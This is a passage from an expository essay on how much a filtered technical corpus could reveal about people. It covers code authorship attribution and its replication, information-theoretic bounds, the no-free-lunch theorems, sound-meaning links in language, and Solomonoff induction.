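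Engelmann and Nissenbaum reply that much of the evidence suffers from *conceptual overfitting*, which means forcing a complicated concept to fit whatever data are easy to get. In a typical study, researchers collect likes, friend counts and other details from social media users who have stated their political affiliation. They train a model on these details and use it to label users who haven't stated theirs. The model may get many labels right, but this doesn't show that it has found anything meaningful about political orientation.

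This is a good scientific criticism of the studies, but it does less to address the worry behind them. US insurers use credit scores to help set premiums because the scores correlate with claims, whether or not anyone can explain why. Someone who wanted to influence voters could likewise use predictions of political orientation without a sound definition of it. Engelmann and Nissenbaum accept that AI inferences undermine rules based only on the type of data, and they recommend also considering who shares the data, with whom and for what purpose.

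Part of the dispute is about how much information counts. Nearly any two facts about a person might be slightly correlated, so the mutual information between them is rarely exactly zero. But if someone's data carry only 0.001 bits about a yes-or-no fact with even odds, no method can get its error rate below about 48%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. For a single person, there may be no more data to collect.

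To learn about people in general, an inferrer can combine evidence from many files. Even at 0.001 nats per file, the minimum was about 3,200 files, and a technical corpus may contain billions. Inferring "everything from everything" is therefore more plausible for humanity as a whole than for the individuals privacy law protects.

But the social media models also had labels to learn from, because some users stated their politics. An inferrer with only code and measurements may find groups of people who behave differently without being able to tell which political views they hold. It does have labels for "sort" and "foot", because the corpus contains both the words and something that fixes their meaning.

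## Measuring how much code reveals about its authors

It is hard to measure how much code reveals about people in general, but easier to measure how much it reveals about its author. Researchers can take programs by known authors, hide the names and count how often a computer picks the right person. This field, *code stylometry*, extends to programs the authorship analysis that scholars have done on prose for well over a century. The success rates can be converted into bits, providing measurements where most estimates rest on guesses.

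### From coding habits to a name

Programmers reveal their identity through small habits in their code, which *I still know it's you! On Challenges in Anonymizing Source Code* (Horlboge, Quiring and colleagues, 2022) sorts into layout, words and syntax. Layout includes where brackets go and whether lines are indented by two spaces or four. Formatting tools can standardise most of it. Word features count names, keywords and symbols, such as how often a C programmer writes "int" rather than "long" for a whole number. Syntax features come from the *syntax tree*, a diagram of how the parts of a program fit inside each other. For example, a loop containing a test that contains a calculation forms a branch with three levels. These patterns are hard to disguise because changing them means rewriting parts of the program.

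*When Coding Style Survives Compilation* (Caliskan, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to compiled programs. These are harder to attribute because a compiler discards the layout, the comments and many of the names when it translates source code into instructions for the processor. The researchers extracted about 705,000 features from 900 programs by 100 authors. They used two disassemblers, which list the instructions in readable form, and a decompiler, which reconstructs rough source code.

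Using all 705,000 features, the researchers identified the right author only about 30% of the time, because most features were absent from most programs. They therefore ranked the features by *information gain*, which is the mutual information between a feature and the author. A habit that splits 100 authors into two equal groups has an information gain of 1 bit, while a quirk that only one of them has provides just 0.08 bits, because it is usually missing. Keeping only the best features, fewer than 2,000, raised accuracy to 90%. The researchers then removed features that largely repeated each other, which left 53 and raised accuracy to 96%.

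The information gains of these 53 features add up to about 35 bits, but picking one author out of 100 takes only 6.6 bits (log₂ 100). Even the final features therefore overlap a great deal, and adding up the bits from separate clues would overestimate the total at least fivefold.

Caliskan and colleagues used the features to predict each program's author with a *random forest*, a collection of decision trees. Each tree applies a series of tests to a program, such as whether an instruction appears more than ten times, and ends with a guess at the author. The researchers built 500 trees, each from a random sample of the programs and with a random choice of features at every step, so that the trees wouldn't all make the same mistakes. The forest's prediction is the author guessed by the most trees.

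A random forest can only attribute code to authors in its training data. The 100 authors were contestants in Google Code Jam, an annual programming contest, and each had solved the same nine problems. The researchers trained the forest on eight labelled programs per author and tested it on the ninth, repeating this until every program had been tested. The programs in each test all solved the same problem, so the forest couldn't distinguish authors by what their programs did. Accuracy was still 65% with one training program per author, and 91% with three.

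### Results and a replication

In the best-known result for source code, from 2015, Aylin Caliskan-Islam (now Caliskan) and colleagues identified who wrote Code Jam programs with 94% accuracy among 1,600 candidates. A 2018 study of compiled programs reported 96% accuracy among 100 contestants and 83% among 600. The same study reached 65% among 50 authors on code from GitHub, where projects differ in subject and may contain other people's code.

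The figures for compiled code now look too high. In *Does Coding Style Really Survive Compilation?*, Ali, Bilgis and colleagues (2025) reran the published software on Code Jam programs. They couldn't get the original dataset, which Caliskan and colleagues had withheld for privacy, so they chose programs by the same criteria. Accuracy among 100 authors was 63%, compared with 96% in the original study. Among 20 authors, it averaged 82% but ranged from 70% to 89%, depending on which authors were in the sample.

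Ali and colleagues also examined which features mattered most. One of the two disassemblers, ndisasm, reads every byte of a file as an instruction, including bytes that store text or tables. Of the 33 top features from ndisasm, 29 were data misread as instructions. Six came from the name of the source file, which the compiler copies into the finished program. In this dataset, the file names contained the contestants' usernames, as in "58808576_timics23.cpp", so the classifier was partly identifying contestants by their usernames.

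When Ali and colleagues restricted the disassembler ndisasm to the real instructions, accuracy in identifying a program's author from 20 candidates fell from 82% to 68%. For programs compiled with optimisation, which rewrites code to run faster, it fell from about 80% to between 54% and 57%. An earlier conference poster, *Atoms of Style*, also found that some of an author's style survives compilation, but that styles become less varied and harder to tell apart.

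Caliskan and colleagues knew that ndisasm confuses data with instructions, but thought a statistical classifier might cope with the errors. In the replication, the errors raised accuracy instead. Since 35 of the original 53 features also came from ndisasm, the errors may well have raised accuracy in the 2018 results too. Ali and colleagues couldn't check this without the original programs.

The replication also included contests up to 2020 instead of 2014 and kept 200 features instead of the original's 53. It skipped the step that removes overlapping features because the published software didn't include it. That step had added only about six percentage points in the original study, so skipping it probably doesn't explain a gap of 33. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that different programs may account for part of the gap. Caliskan gave feedback on a draft of the replication.

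For a developer filtering a corpus, a username in a file name counts as information about the author, even though it has nothing to do with style. Usernames are much easier to remove than stylistic habits, so how well a filter can work depends on which of the two reveals the author.

### Converting accuracy into bits

Fano's inequality converts these accuracies into the least information that a program must carry about its author. For N equally likely authors and an error rate of P_e, its tighter form is

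$$I \ge \log_2 N - H_2(P_e) - P_e \log_2(N-1)$$

For 94% accuracy among 1,600 authors, this gives

$$I \ge 10.64 - 0.33 - 0.64 \approx 9.7 \text{ bits}$$

The following table applies the same formula to the other results.

| Study | Material | Authors | Accuracy | Bits to pick one author | Least bits carried |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Caliskan-Islam and colleagues | Source code, Code Jam | 1,600 | 94% | 10.6 | 9.7 |
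| Caliskan and colleagues | Compiled code, Code Jam | 100 | 96% | 6.6 | 6.1 |
| Caliskan and colleagues | Compiled code, Code Jam | 600 | 83% | 9.2 | 7.0 |
| Caliskan and colleagues | Compiled code, GitHub | 50 | 65% | 5.6 | 2.7 |
| Ali and colleagues | Compiled code, Code Jam | 100 | 63% | 6.6 | 3.2 |

Accuracy alone can be misleading. Going from 100 to 600 candidates lowered accuracy from 96% to 83%, but raised the minimum information from 6.1 to 7.0 bits, because picking someone from a longer list is harder. A test with 100 candidates can't demonstrate more than 6.6 bits, even if the code is enough to pick its author out of a million people.

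The replication lowers the minimum information that compiled code reveals about its author from 6.1 to 3.2 bits. Removing the names and other symbols stored in the compiled files lowers it further. With these removed, Ali and colleagues identified the author from 20 candidates with 58% accuracy, which requires at least 1.5 of a possible 4.3 bits.

### An index into a list

The 9.7 bits help identify which of 1,600 known people wrote a piece of code, but they don't describe that person's mind. A four-digit cloakroom ticket likewise carries 13.3 bits about whose coat it is, but nothing about what the owner is like. Coding style is a little more revealing than a ticket because it consists of things a person does, but a preference for "int" over "long" is very weak evidence of what someone wants or fears.

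These bits can also add up to a large number without adding information about the targets counted earlier. Matching a million files to a million different authors takes about 20 million bits, which is more than the estimate for an adult's English. An inferrer that had all 20 million would mainly have learned that programmers have consistent individual habits, and would know almost nothing more about human language, psychology or institutions.

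Coding style also can't identify an author by name without labelled samples. An inferrer that has none can still group files by style and conclude that one person probably wrote a particular set of forty. Rosenblum and colleagues grouped compiled programs this way in 2011, and the 2018 study built on their work. If the filter misses a single copyright notice or file name in the set, the inferrer can attach a name to all forty files, though the name will mean little unless the corpus contains something else about that person.

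### Skill, native language and region

A developer may worry less about code revealing names than about it revealing traits that many people share, such as programming skill. There is some evidence that code reveals skill. Caliskan and colleagues found that contestants who got further in Code Jam were easier to identify from their code, and suggested that programmers develop a more distinctive style with experience. Another possible reason is that later rounds have harder problems, which may need longer programs that contain more clues.

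*I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (Bisztray, Gruschka and colleagues, 2025) describes attempts to infer skill directly. Bamidis and colleagues trained a language model for code to classify snippets by the author's skill level and field. Dev2Vec estimates expertise from the libraries a developer uses and from project descriptions and reports of past problems, though a strict filter would delete much of that text. If skill has four equally common levels, a perfect classifier would provide 2 bits of information about each author's skill.

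Neither the 2018 study nor its replication tested whether code reveals an author's native language or region. Names and comments often reveal the language. For example, a programmer who calls a variable "anzahl" (German for "number") probably speaks German. Renaming the variables removes this clue, but other clues to region would remain, such as a page size set to A4, which suggests the program was probably not written for users in the United States or Canada. If a fifth of all programs are for users in those two countries (an invented share), ruling them out provides 0.3 bits of information.

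Skill, language and region are all facts about the author, so a file can't contain more bits about any of them than about the author's exact identity. But the figures in the table are minimums, so they don't limit how much a file can reveal about these traits. A file with at least 3.2 bits about its author's identity might contain many more.

### Language models as attributors

Newer classifiers start from language models already trained on large amounts of code. In *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models*, Dipongkor, Yao and Moran (2025) trained seven such models to identify who wrote the programs in six datasets, each with 20 to 198 authors. On the five datasets from Code Jam and GitHub, their best model was right 96% to 100% of the time. On the sixth, with 198 authors from LeetCode, a website for practising programming problems, it was right 74% of the time.

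An older neural network trained from scratch scored only 32% on the same LeetCode programs. Both systems had the same files and labels, so much of the improvement probably came from what the language model had already learned about code. But some of the test programs may have been in the language model's earlier training data.

The LeetCode results also show that code reveals less about its author when it is short or when the task leaves the programmer few choices. The best model attributed 50% of snippets with at most 50 tokens to the right author, compared with 82% of snippets with 501 to 1,000 tokens. Programs for the problem "Power of Two" were among those the models got wrong most often, because most people choose the same fast solution.

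Dipongkor and colleagues similarly argue that C++ programmers write more alike than C# programmers. Their best model reached 95% accuracy on C# programs but only 72% on C++, although the dataset contained far more C++. But only four people in the dataset wrote C#, while 142 wrote C++. A model that recognised the language as C# could narrow the candidates to four, so identifying the author would take at most 2 more bits. For C++, it could take up to 7.1 bits, so the lower accuracy on C++ may represent more information.

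Some language models don't need special training to identify a program's author. Bisztray and colleagues cite work by Choi and colleagues in which GPT-4 identified authors with 65% to 69% accuracy in datasets with more than 500 people, using one sample program per person. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so newer models may do better.

Most of these experiments are easier than attributing code in practice. Horváth, Pietriková and Spinellis (2026), in *Bridging Behavioral Biometrics and Source Code Stylometry*, reviewed 47 studies and found that most used a closed list of candidates and a small number of datasets. Contestants work alone and in a hurry, whereas colleagues on a large project often follow the same style guide and edit each other's code. Ali and colleagues also cite a warning that Code Jam contestants tend to copy snippets from one of their own programs to the next. These snippets can make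 authors look more identifiable than their habits alone would.

With a closed list, the classifier also has to name somebody even if the real author isn't on it. Caliskan and colleagues let their classifier reject a program when its vote was too close, and tested it on 1,800 programs, half of them by people who weren't on the list. With the best cut-off, about 90% of its decisions were right. A rejection counted as right if the programmer wasn't on the list or if the classifier would otherwise have named the wrong person.

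### Attempts to disguise style

Researchers usually study how to disguise who wrote a piece of code for the sake of privacy, since people who write tools to get around censorship may be in danger if a government identifies them. A developer who wants to filter a corpus has the same technical problem, and Horlboge and colleagues proved that it has no general solution.

A tool that makes every program perfectly anonymous, so that no method can tell which of several people wrote it, can't exist. If two people wrote programs that do the same thing, the tool would have to turn them into identical code, because any remaining difference could reveal who wrote which. Programs that do different things would still come out different, so anyone could check whether two programs do the same thing by running the tool on both and comparing the results. But computer scientists have proved that no algorithm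 can do this for all programs.

The proof rules out a tool that works for every program, but a developer doesn't need one. They could keep only programs simple enough to standardise, which would shrink the corpus, or accept that a few bits of information about the authors will remain.

Horlboge and colleagues also tested practical ways to disguise programs by 30 developers, including standardising the code, imitating someone else's style, and obfuscation (deliberately making code hard to read). All of these worked at first, but once the classifier had trained on disguised programs, it could identify up to 24% of the developers even after the strongest obfuscation, compared with 3.3% by guessing. By Fano's inequality, that accuracy requires at least 0.4 bits of information about who wrote the code, out of a possible 4.9. The obfuscation worked fairly well for a single program, but someone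 with many programs by the same developer could combine the clues left in each.

Editing code can mislead a particular classifier without removing the information about who wrote it. Bisztray and colleagues cite an experiment in which small edits misled two leading classifiers 99% of the time. Even if an edit makes Alice's code look like Bob's to one classifier, another might still recognise it as Alice's, or learn to recognise the edit.

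Dipongkor and colleagues tested ways to disguise who wrote a program. They had GPT-4 rewrite LeetCode solutions, then submitted the results to the website to check that they still worked. The most effective changes included removing comments and unused code, adding messages and changing the order of a program's operations. Most of the language models were harder to fool than the older neural network. Removing comments from a corpus for other reasons would therefore also make attribution somewhat harder, but wouldn't prevent it.

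### When an AI model is the author

Code can also reveal which language model wrote it. Bisztray and colleagues collected 32,000 C programs written by eight models and trained a classifier to identify which model wrote each one. Among five leading models of the time, it was right in 95.4% of cases, so the code must carry at least 2.0 of the 2.3 bits needed to identify the model. The classifier also distinguished two closely related models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, with 97.6% accuracy.

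Tihanyi, Cherif and colleagues (2025) extended this to 20 models and 50,000 JavaScript programs in *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript*. They report 88.5% accuracy, though their detailed results give 86%, possibly because those came from a faster, slightly less precise training method. Reaching either accuracy requires more than 3 bits of information about which model wrote a program. When they shortened all the names in the programs, accuracy fell only to 84%, so the classifier must have relied largely on how the models structure their code.

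The programs in the main test came from 250 tasks, and each model had solved every task ten times, so some of the classifier's accuracy may come from seeing similar solutions in training. But a smaller classifier for five models lost only one or two percentage points of accuracy on 500 programs written for new tasks. The differences between models therefore seem real, though they may change with every new release.

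If an AI is trained only on recent technical material, its corpus may contain a lot of code that no person wrote. Identifying one of 20 models takes 4.3 bits of information, compared with 26.6 bits for one of 100 million programmers. If a few models write most of the code, the corpus will reveal less about the habits of individual programmers.

But code written by language models could reveal more about people in general. The models learn from web text, including material that the developers of a technical corpus want to leave out. If someone asks a model for a program to test a customer database, the model has to invent customers, probably with common first names and plausible addresses. It may also explain the code in comments that a human programmer wouldn't have bothered to write. A file that looks purely technical can therefore contain information about people that the model learned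 from web text. Users' requests for programs add more information, because they show what the users wanted.

Developers could try to detect AI-written code and remove it, but the classifiers described here choose from a fixed list of models, with no category for human authors. A classifier trained to recognize 20 models will attribute a new model's code to one of those 20. A simpler option would be to use only code archived before 2021, when GitHub released an early version of its Copilot coding assistant. That would exclude nearly all code written by language models, but also every technical advance since then.

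## Whether no-free-lunch theorems limit the inference

A technical corpus contains some facts about people directly, such as the first day of the week in each country. To learn more, an inferrer has to generalise to cases it hasn't seen. The *no-free-lunch theorems* appear to rule this out, because they show that all learning methods do equally well on unseen cases when averaged over all possible worlds with equal weight. If that average described our world, a developer could hide any fact by deleting it from the corpus, because nothing left would help an inferrer guess it.

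### A proof with three islands

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, prove a simple version. It has a finite set of items, each of which has one true label from a finite set Y. The inferrer sees the labels of some items, the training set. A method then guesses the labels of the remaining items, and its loss is the proportion of these guesses that are wrong. If every possible labelling is equally likely, the expected loss is the same for every method and depends only on |Y|, the number of labels:

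$$\frac{|Y| - 1}{|Y|}$$

This is the same as for random guessing. With two labels, every method gets half of the unseen cases wrong.

Suppose that three islands each drive on the left (L) or the right (R). The inferrer knows about the first island and has to guess the other two. One method, the copier, guesses that they drive on the same side as the first. Another, the contrarian, guesses the opposite. There are only eight possible worlds:

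| Island 1 (seen) | Island 2 | Island 3 | Copier's loss | Contrarian's loss |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| L | L | L | 0 | 1 |
| L | L | R | ½ | ½ |
| L | R | L | ½ | ½ |
| L | R | R | 1 | 0 |
| R | L | L | 1 | 0 |
| R | L | R | ½ | ½ |
| R | R | L | ½ | ½ |
| R | R | R | 0 | 1 |
| Average | | | ½ | ½ |

The same holds for all 16 possible methods. Once the inferrer has seen the first island, four worlds remain. Whatever two guesses it makes, both are right in one of these worlds, one is right in two of them, and neither is right in the fourth. The general proof works the same way. Whatever labels the inferrer has seen, an unseen item is equally likely to have any of the |Y| labels, so every guess is right with probability 1/|Y|. The mutual information between the seen and unseen labels is therefore zero.

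Learning from mistakes doesn't help either. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, imagine someone who predicts each morning whether the day's oatmeal will be tasty, and then finds out. Over three days there are 128 possible methods and eight histories. Every method gets all three days right in one history, two days right in three histories, one day right in three histories, and no days right in one history.

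### What Wolpert claimed

David Wolpert's original theorem, from 1996, is more general because it allows chance in both the world and the learning method. It also counts only errors on cases outside the training data. Wolpert concluded that, with suitable weighting, for any two methods, the first beats the second in as many situations as the second beats the first.

Cross-validation is a standard way to choose between learning methods. Researchers hold back part of their data, test each method on it and keep the one that does best. The no-free-lunch theorems imply that, on average over all possible worlds, this does only as well as "anti-cross-validation", which keeps the method that does worst.

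Wolpert argued that nobody can justify preferring one method over another without assuming something about the world. He didn't claim that all methods do equally well in practice. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, adds that the theorems give no reason to weight all possible problems equally. They show that a method's success depends on how well it fits the problems it is used on.

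### Why equal weights prevent learning

Critics reply that equal weights describe a world without structure. Lattimore and Hutter point out that even if the sky had been blue for 1,000 years, equal weights would make it as likely to be green tomorrow as blue. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite a 1995 analysis by Rao and colleagues, who call this the definition of a random universe in which learning is impossible. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) concludes that learning is possible only if such artificial cases are excluded.

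Even a slight suspicion that the world has structure can be enough. Suppose an inferrer puts 99% of its belief in equal weights and 1% in the idea that all islands drive on the same side, with left and right equally likely. It then learns that ten islands all drive on the left. The odds that they all follow one rule, as opposed to agreeing by chance, are now

$$0.005 : \frac{0.99}{2^{10}} \approx 5.2 : 1$$

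The inferrer should therefore be 84% sure of the rule, and 92% sure that the next island drives on the left. After twenty islands, it should be more than 99.9% sure of both.

But unequal weights help only if they connect the cases an inferrer has seen to the ones it hasn't. It might be 90% sure that the first island drives on the left and have no idea about the others. Its weights are then unequal, but it still learns nothing about the other islands from seeing the first.

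### Preferring simple explanations

Lattimore and Hutter propose a prior that connects cases by giving more weight to labellings that a short program can produce. They prove that, under this prior, some method has an expected loss below one half if the labels are yes-or-no, the training set contains all but a fixed number of the items, and the total number of items is large enough.

Lattimore and Hutter's proof uses a method that guesses "yes" for the remaining items if every item so far was a "yes". A very short program can label everything "yes", so the probability of this labelling never falls below a fixed minimum, however many items there are. A program that labels everything "yes" except for a few particular items has to specify which ones, and that takes more bits as the number of items grows. They call the result "extremely weak" because the gain over guessing may be tiny. Wolpert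 replies that they simply assumed a particular prior, which is consistent with his theorem. He is right, but they argue that this prior is a more sensible assumption than equal weights.

Even with this prior, the choice of training data matters a great deal. Lattimore and Hutter give the example of 16 strings of four binary digits, where the correct label of each string is its first digit. Suppose the inferrer sees only the eight strings that start with 0. The simplest rule that fits is "the label is always 0", which is wrong for all the remaining strings. With a random selection of strings, it would probably find the right rule. (They note that the example is too small for this to be strictly true.)

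A filtered corpus is more like the first selection, because the developer deliberately leaves out one kind of case. An inferrer that has read only about engines and stars could apply the simplest rules it knows to people and reach badly wrong conclusions about them. Filtering can therefore work even in a world full of structure. How well it works depends on how cleanly the filter separates people from everything else, and many facts in technical files depend on both.

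### Evidence that real data are simple

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, tested whether real data have the structure that the theorem leaves out. They trained neural networks to predict the labels in various datasets, then used the predictions to compress the labels. If a network gives the correct label y of an item x the probability p(y|x), storing all the labels takes about

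$$-\sum_i \log_2 p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

bits, plus the bits needed to describe the network itself. With random yes-or-no labels, the chance of saving 100 bits by any method is less than one in 10²⁹. The researchers achieved large savings on most of the tables of data they tried, and on two collections of labelled photographs.

They also found that neural networks favour simple patterns, even in data they weren't designed for. When they rearranged tables about airline delays and advertisement clicks into images and gave them to networks designed for photographs, the networks still did well on new cases. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, gave much higher probabilities to number sequences that came from short formulas. Untrained language models with random parameters had a similar preference. An AI trained only on technical files would therefore probably start with some preference for simplicity.

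Simplicity also limits how badly a rule can fail on new cases. If describing the rule takes K bits and it has been tested on n examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ

$$\text{error on new cases} \le \text{error on the examples} + \sqrt{\frac{K \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With a 10,000-bit rule, a million examples and 99% confidence, the last term is about 6 percentage points. But the guarantee holds only for new cases from the same source as the examples, so it doesn't cover the human facts that a filter has removed.

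The datasets may also make the world look more orderly than it is. Researchers usually collect data in which they expect the features to predict the labels, such as photographs of cats labeled "cat". The results are good evidence against equal weights in general, but they don't show that every fact about people is connected to something in a technical corpus.

### Where the bias comes from

Sterkenburg and Grünwald agree that nobody has justified equal weights, and they reject Wolpert's claim that all methods are equivalent. But they defend a weaker conclusion that doesn't need equal weights. For any method that uses only data, there is a situation in which it does badly and another method does well. Every such method therefore has an *inductive bias*, a tendency to favour some conclusions over others, and this tendency doesn't come from the data alone.

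They don't think this makes all methods equally unjustified. Besides the data, many standard methods take a set of hypotheses that the user considers plausible. Learning theory can then prove that a method does about as well as that set allows, and show why cross-validation makes more sense than its opposite.

An inferrer starts with a bias, which affects how many bits about people the corpus has to provide. A general preference for short programs provides few of those bits. People have shaped the bias of a model trained on web text in many ways, so the no-free-lunch theorems offer little reassurance about what such a model could infer from filtered files.

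### Arbitrary facts and predictable ones

Some facts about people resemble the labels in the theorem more closely than others do. An inferrer could predict that drivers in the same country keep to the same side of the road, because otherwise they would collide, but it couldn't work out from this which side they chose.

Most pairings of sound and meaning seem to be just as arbitrary. Suppose an inferrer has learned 39,000 of 40,000 English words and has to match the remaining 1,000 words to the remaining 1,000 concepts. If the pairings are arbitrary, it still needs about 8,500 bits of information, because the pairings it already knows only eliminate those words and concepts as candidates.

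Other facts about language follow from the human body. *Speech adapts to differences in dentition within and across populations* links differences in people's teeth to their use of sounds such as "v", which English speakers make with the lower lip and upper teeth. An inferrer that knew enough about jaws could guess something about these sounds. Efficiency also matters, because people save effort by keeping their most common words short, and words for "I" and "you" do tend to be short around the world. *Systematicity between Forms and Meanings across Languages Supports Efficient Communication* (2026) argues that regular patterns in pronouns and verb endings also make communication more efficient. For example, someone who knows "walked" and "talked" can guess "jumped".

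Word order is partly predictable. *With or Without a System* describes experiments in which people learned phrases in an invented language, each with a noun and a single modifier, such as an adjective or a word like "this". When they had to combine two modifiers, they tended to put the adjective closer to the noun. A noun, an adjective and "this" can come in six orders, and ruling out the two in which "this" separates the adjective from the noun reduces the information needed to specify the order from 2.6 bits to 2. But the participants were human, so the experiments don't show that a reasoner unfamiliar with people would expect the same order.

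### How much a word's sound reveals

Linguists have measured how arbitrary the link is between a word's sound and its meaning. In *Meaning to Form*, Pimentel, McCarthy and colleagues (2019) trained two neural networks to predict each sound in a word from the sounds before it. One network also received a representation of the word's meaning, derived from the words that appear near it in ordinary text. The difference in average surprisal between the two networks is an estimate of the mutual information between sound and meaning.

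For English, the network without the meaning needed 3.401 bits per sound, and adding the meaning reduced this by 0.110 bits, or about 3%. Part of the reduction came from differences between word classes, such as nouns and verbs. After controlling for word class, the reduction was 0.084 bits in English, 0.089 in Dutch and 0.154 in German.

At 0.110 bits per sound, a word of five sounds carries 0.55 bits of information about its meaning. For 40,000 words, that would be about 22,000 bits, or 4% of the 553,809 bits needed to match every word to its concept. But the network learned the English patterns from roughly 4,800 words whose meanings it was given. At 15.3 bits each, those examples supplied about 74,000 bits, more than three times as much as the patterns would provide.

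These estimates could be too high or too low, because each network gives only an upper limit on the true uncertainty and the estimates are differences between two such limits. The crude descriptions of meaning probably hid some connections, but some of the patterns were remains of old prefixes, like the "con-" in "conceal". Pimentel and colleagues also tested 106 languages with about 1,000 words each. Meaning accounted for 1.4% of the uncertainty on average, but only 0.2% after allowing for word class. Weak patterns are hard to detect in such small vocabularies.

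An inferrer that knows no English can use only patterns that languages share. Blasi, Wichmann and colleagues (2016), in *Sound-meaning association biases evidenced across thousands of languages*, examined up to 100 basic words in nearly two-thirds of the world's languages. They found that words for "tongue" often contain an "l" and words for "nose" an "n", even in unrelated languages. They call many of these associations strong, but a strong association can still carry very little information. If "l" appeared in 20% of all words and 30% of words for "tongue" (invented figures), checking whether a word for "tongue" contains an "l" would provide only 0.04 bits on average.

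Pimentel, Roark and colleagues later measured the overall effect in *Finding Concept-specific Biases in Form-Meaning Associations* (2021), using word lists from 5,189 languages. They trained their networks on languages from some parts of the world and tested them on languages from another, so that common ancestry and borrowing would have little effect. Knowing a word's meaning reduced the uncertainty about each sound by 0.012 bits out of 3.857, or 0.3%. When they separated languages only by family, the reduction rose to 0.020 bits, which suggests that contact between neighbouring languages creates some of the similarity.

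Of the 100 concepts, 26 showed a reliable connection with sound, but English words showed none on average. Pimentel and colleagues caution that even the small overall effect may come from shared history, which they couldn't rule out. If 0.012 bits per sound held for the whole vocabulary, 40,000 words of five sounds would provide 2,400 bits about the matching, less than half a percent of the number needed to specify it.

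People can nevertheless make some use of these patterns. Hayakawa and Marian (2023), in *Sound-meaning associations allow listeners to infer the meaning of foreign language words*, played 45 pairs of opposites in nine languages to people who spoke only English. When asked which word in each pair had which meaning, the listeners did better than chance in every language. But beating chance can take very little information. For example, getting 60% of such questions right requires only 0.03 bits per question.

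Experiments with invented words show a clearer effect. Most people pair "bouba" with a rounded shape and "kiki" with a spiky one. *The bouba/kiki effect is robust across cultures and writing systems* (Ćwiek, Fuchs and colleagues, 2022) found this in many cultures, but it isn't universal. In a similar test reported in *When Does Maluma/Takete Fail?*, only 11 of 24 speakers of Syuba, a language of Nepal, made the expected choice. Researchers also pick these words and shapes to bring out the effect, so the results are weak evidence about ordinary vocabulary.

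Equal weights are therefore a good approximation for pairings of sound and meaning, but only if the inferrer has no evidence besides the sound. If the corpus also shows how people use a word, the inferrer can compare its links to other words with the links between concepts, as in the example of the Welsh word "siarc". If a function is called "sort", the inferrer can learn even more about the word by running the function.

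### A test for each fact

An auditor therefore can't use the no-free-lunch theorems to declare a whole corpus safe. For each fact that the developer wants to hide, the auditor should ask how much structure connects it to what the corpus contains. The answer is the mutual information between the fact and the corpus, and what matters for secrecy is how many bits the inferrer still lacks:

| Fact | Connection to the corpus | Bits needed at first | Bits still needed |
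|---|---|---:|---:|
| Side of the road in one country | Position of the steering wheel in a drawing | 1 | 0.47 |
| Which of 40,000 words means "sort" | A function with that name | 15.3 | Close to 0 |
| Which of 40,000 words means "love" | Sound, given the patterns of English | 15.3 | 14.8 |
| Which of 40,000 words means "love" | Sound, given only patterns shared by languages | 15.3 | 15.2 |

The figures for "love" assume that words average five sounds and that the corpus doesn't show how people use "love". The steering-wheel figure assumes, as before, that nine in ten cars have the wheel on the side away from the kerb.

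The test also shows that deleting every copy of a fact hides it if the fact is arbitrary and nothing else in the corpus points to it. If the filter misses a copy of such a fact, that copy reveals little else. A fact connected to many others, such as the size of the human body, is much harder to hide.

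## What an ideal inferrer could extract

An inferrer's prior partly determines how well it can use the connections between technical files and facts about people. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that favours simple explanations and covers every process a computer can simulate. Predicting with this prior is called *Solomonoff induction*. No computer can carry out the method exactly, but mathematicians have proved a good deal about it, so it can stand in for an inferrer limited only by its data.

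### A prior over programs

Imagine feeding a universal computer with random bits from coin tosses. Most of the input will be nonsense, but now and then the bits will form a working program. A particular program of ℓ bits comes up with probability 2^−ℓ. Solomonoff's prior gives each string x the probability that the computer's output starts with x:

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x\ldots} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

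Here U is the universal computer, and the sum covers every program p whose output starts with x, except those that only add useless bits to the end of a program already counted. Each extra bit halves a program's contribution, so the shortest programs matter most. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) note in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that M(x) is therefore roughly 2^−K(x).

They also describe a version that lists processes instead of programs. It includes every process, such as a biased coin, whose probabilities a computer can calculate or at least approach from below, and gives each process ν the weight 2^−K(ν). The two versions agree up to a constant factor.

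The following example uses only four processes, with invented program lengths, and the inferrer sees the string 0101.

| Process | Length in bits | Prior weight | Probability of 0101 | Weight × probability | Belief afterwards |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Only zeros | 3 | 64/512 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Fair coin tosses | 4 | 32/512 | 1/16 | 2/512 | 11% |
| 0 and 1 alternate | 5 | 16/512 | 1 | 16/512 | 84% |
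| 0101, then only ones | 9 | 1/512 | 1 | 1/512 | 5% |

The string rules out the simplest process. The last two processes fit it equally well, but the last one has to spell out the data, and its extra four bits make it 16 times less likely than the other. The inferrer assigns an 89% probability to the next symbol being 0. If it is 0, the inferrer's belief in alternation rises to 94%.

### The convergence theorem

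Suppose that a process μ produces a stream of zeros and ones, and that the shortest program for calculating its probabilities has K(μ) bits. At step t, let μ_t be the true probability that the next symbol is 1, given all the symbols so far, and let M_t be the inferrer's probability. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the total squared error is finite. Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, gives the limit as

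$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}\left[(M_t-\mu_t)^2\right] \le \frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu) + \text{constant}$$

where 𝔼 is the average over the streams that μ could produce. If K(μ) is 1,000 bits, the total is at most about 347, ignoring the constant. The inferrer's probability can then be wrong by 0.1 or more about 34,700 times on average, however long the stream is.

Rathmanner and Hutter give a limit of K(μ) ln 2, which is twice as high because they add up the squared errors for both symbols. If the inferrer gives 1 a probability of 0.7 when the true probability is 0.9, it also gives 0 a probability of 0.3 instead of 0.1. Each error is 0.2, so the squares add up to 0.08, compared with 0.04 for one symbol. The doubling is exact only if the inferrer's two probabilities add up to one. Under M they can add up to less, because some programs print x and then nothing more, so Hutter rescales the probabilities.

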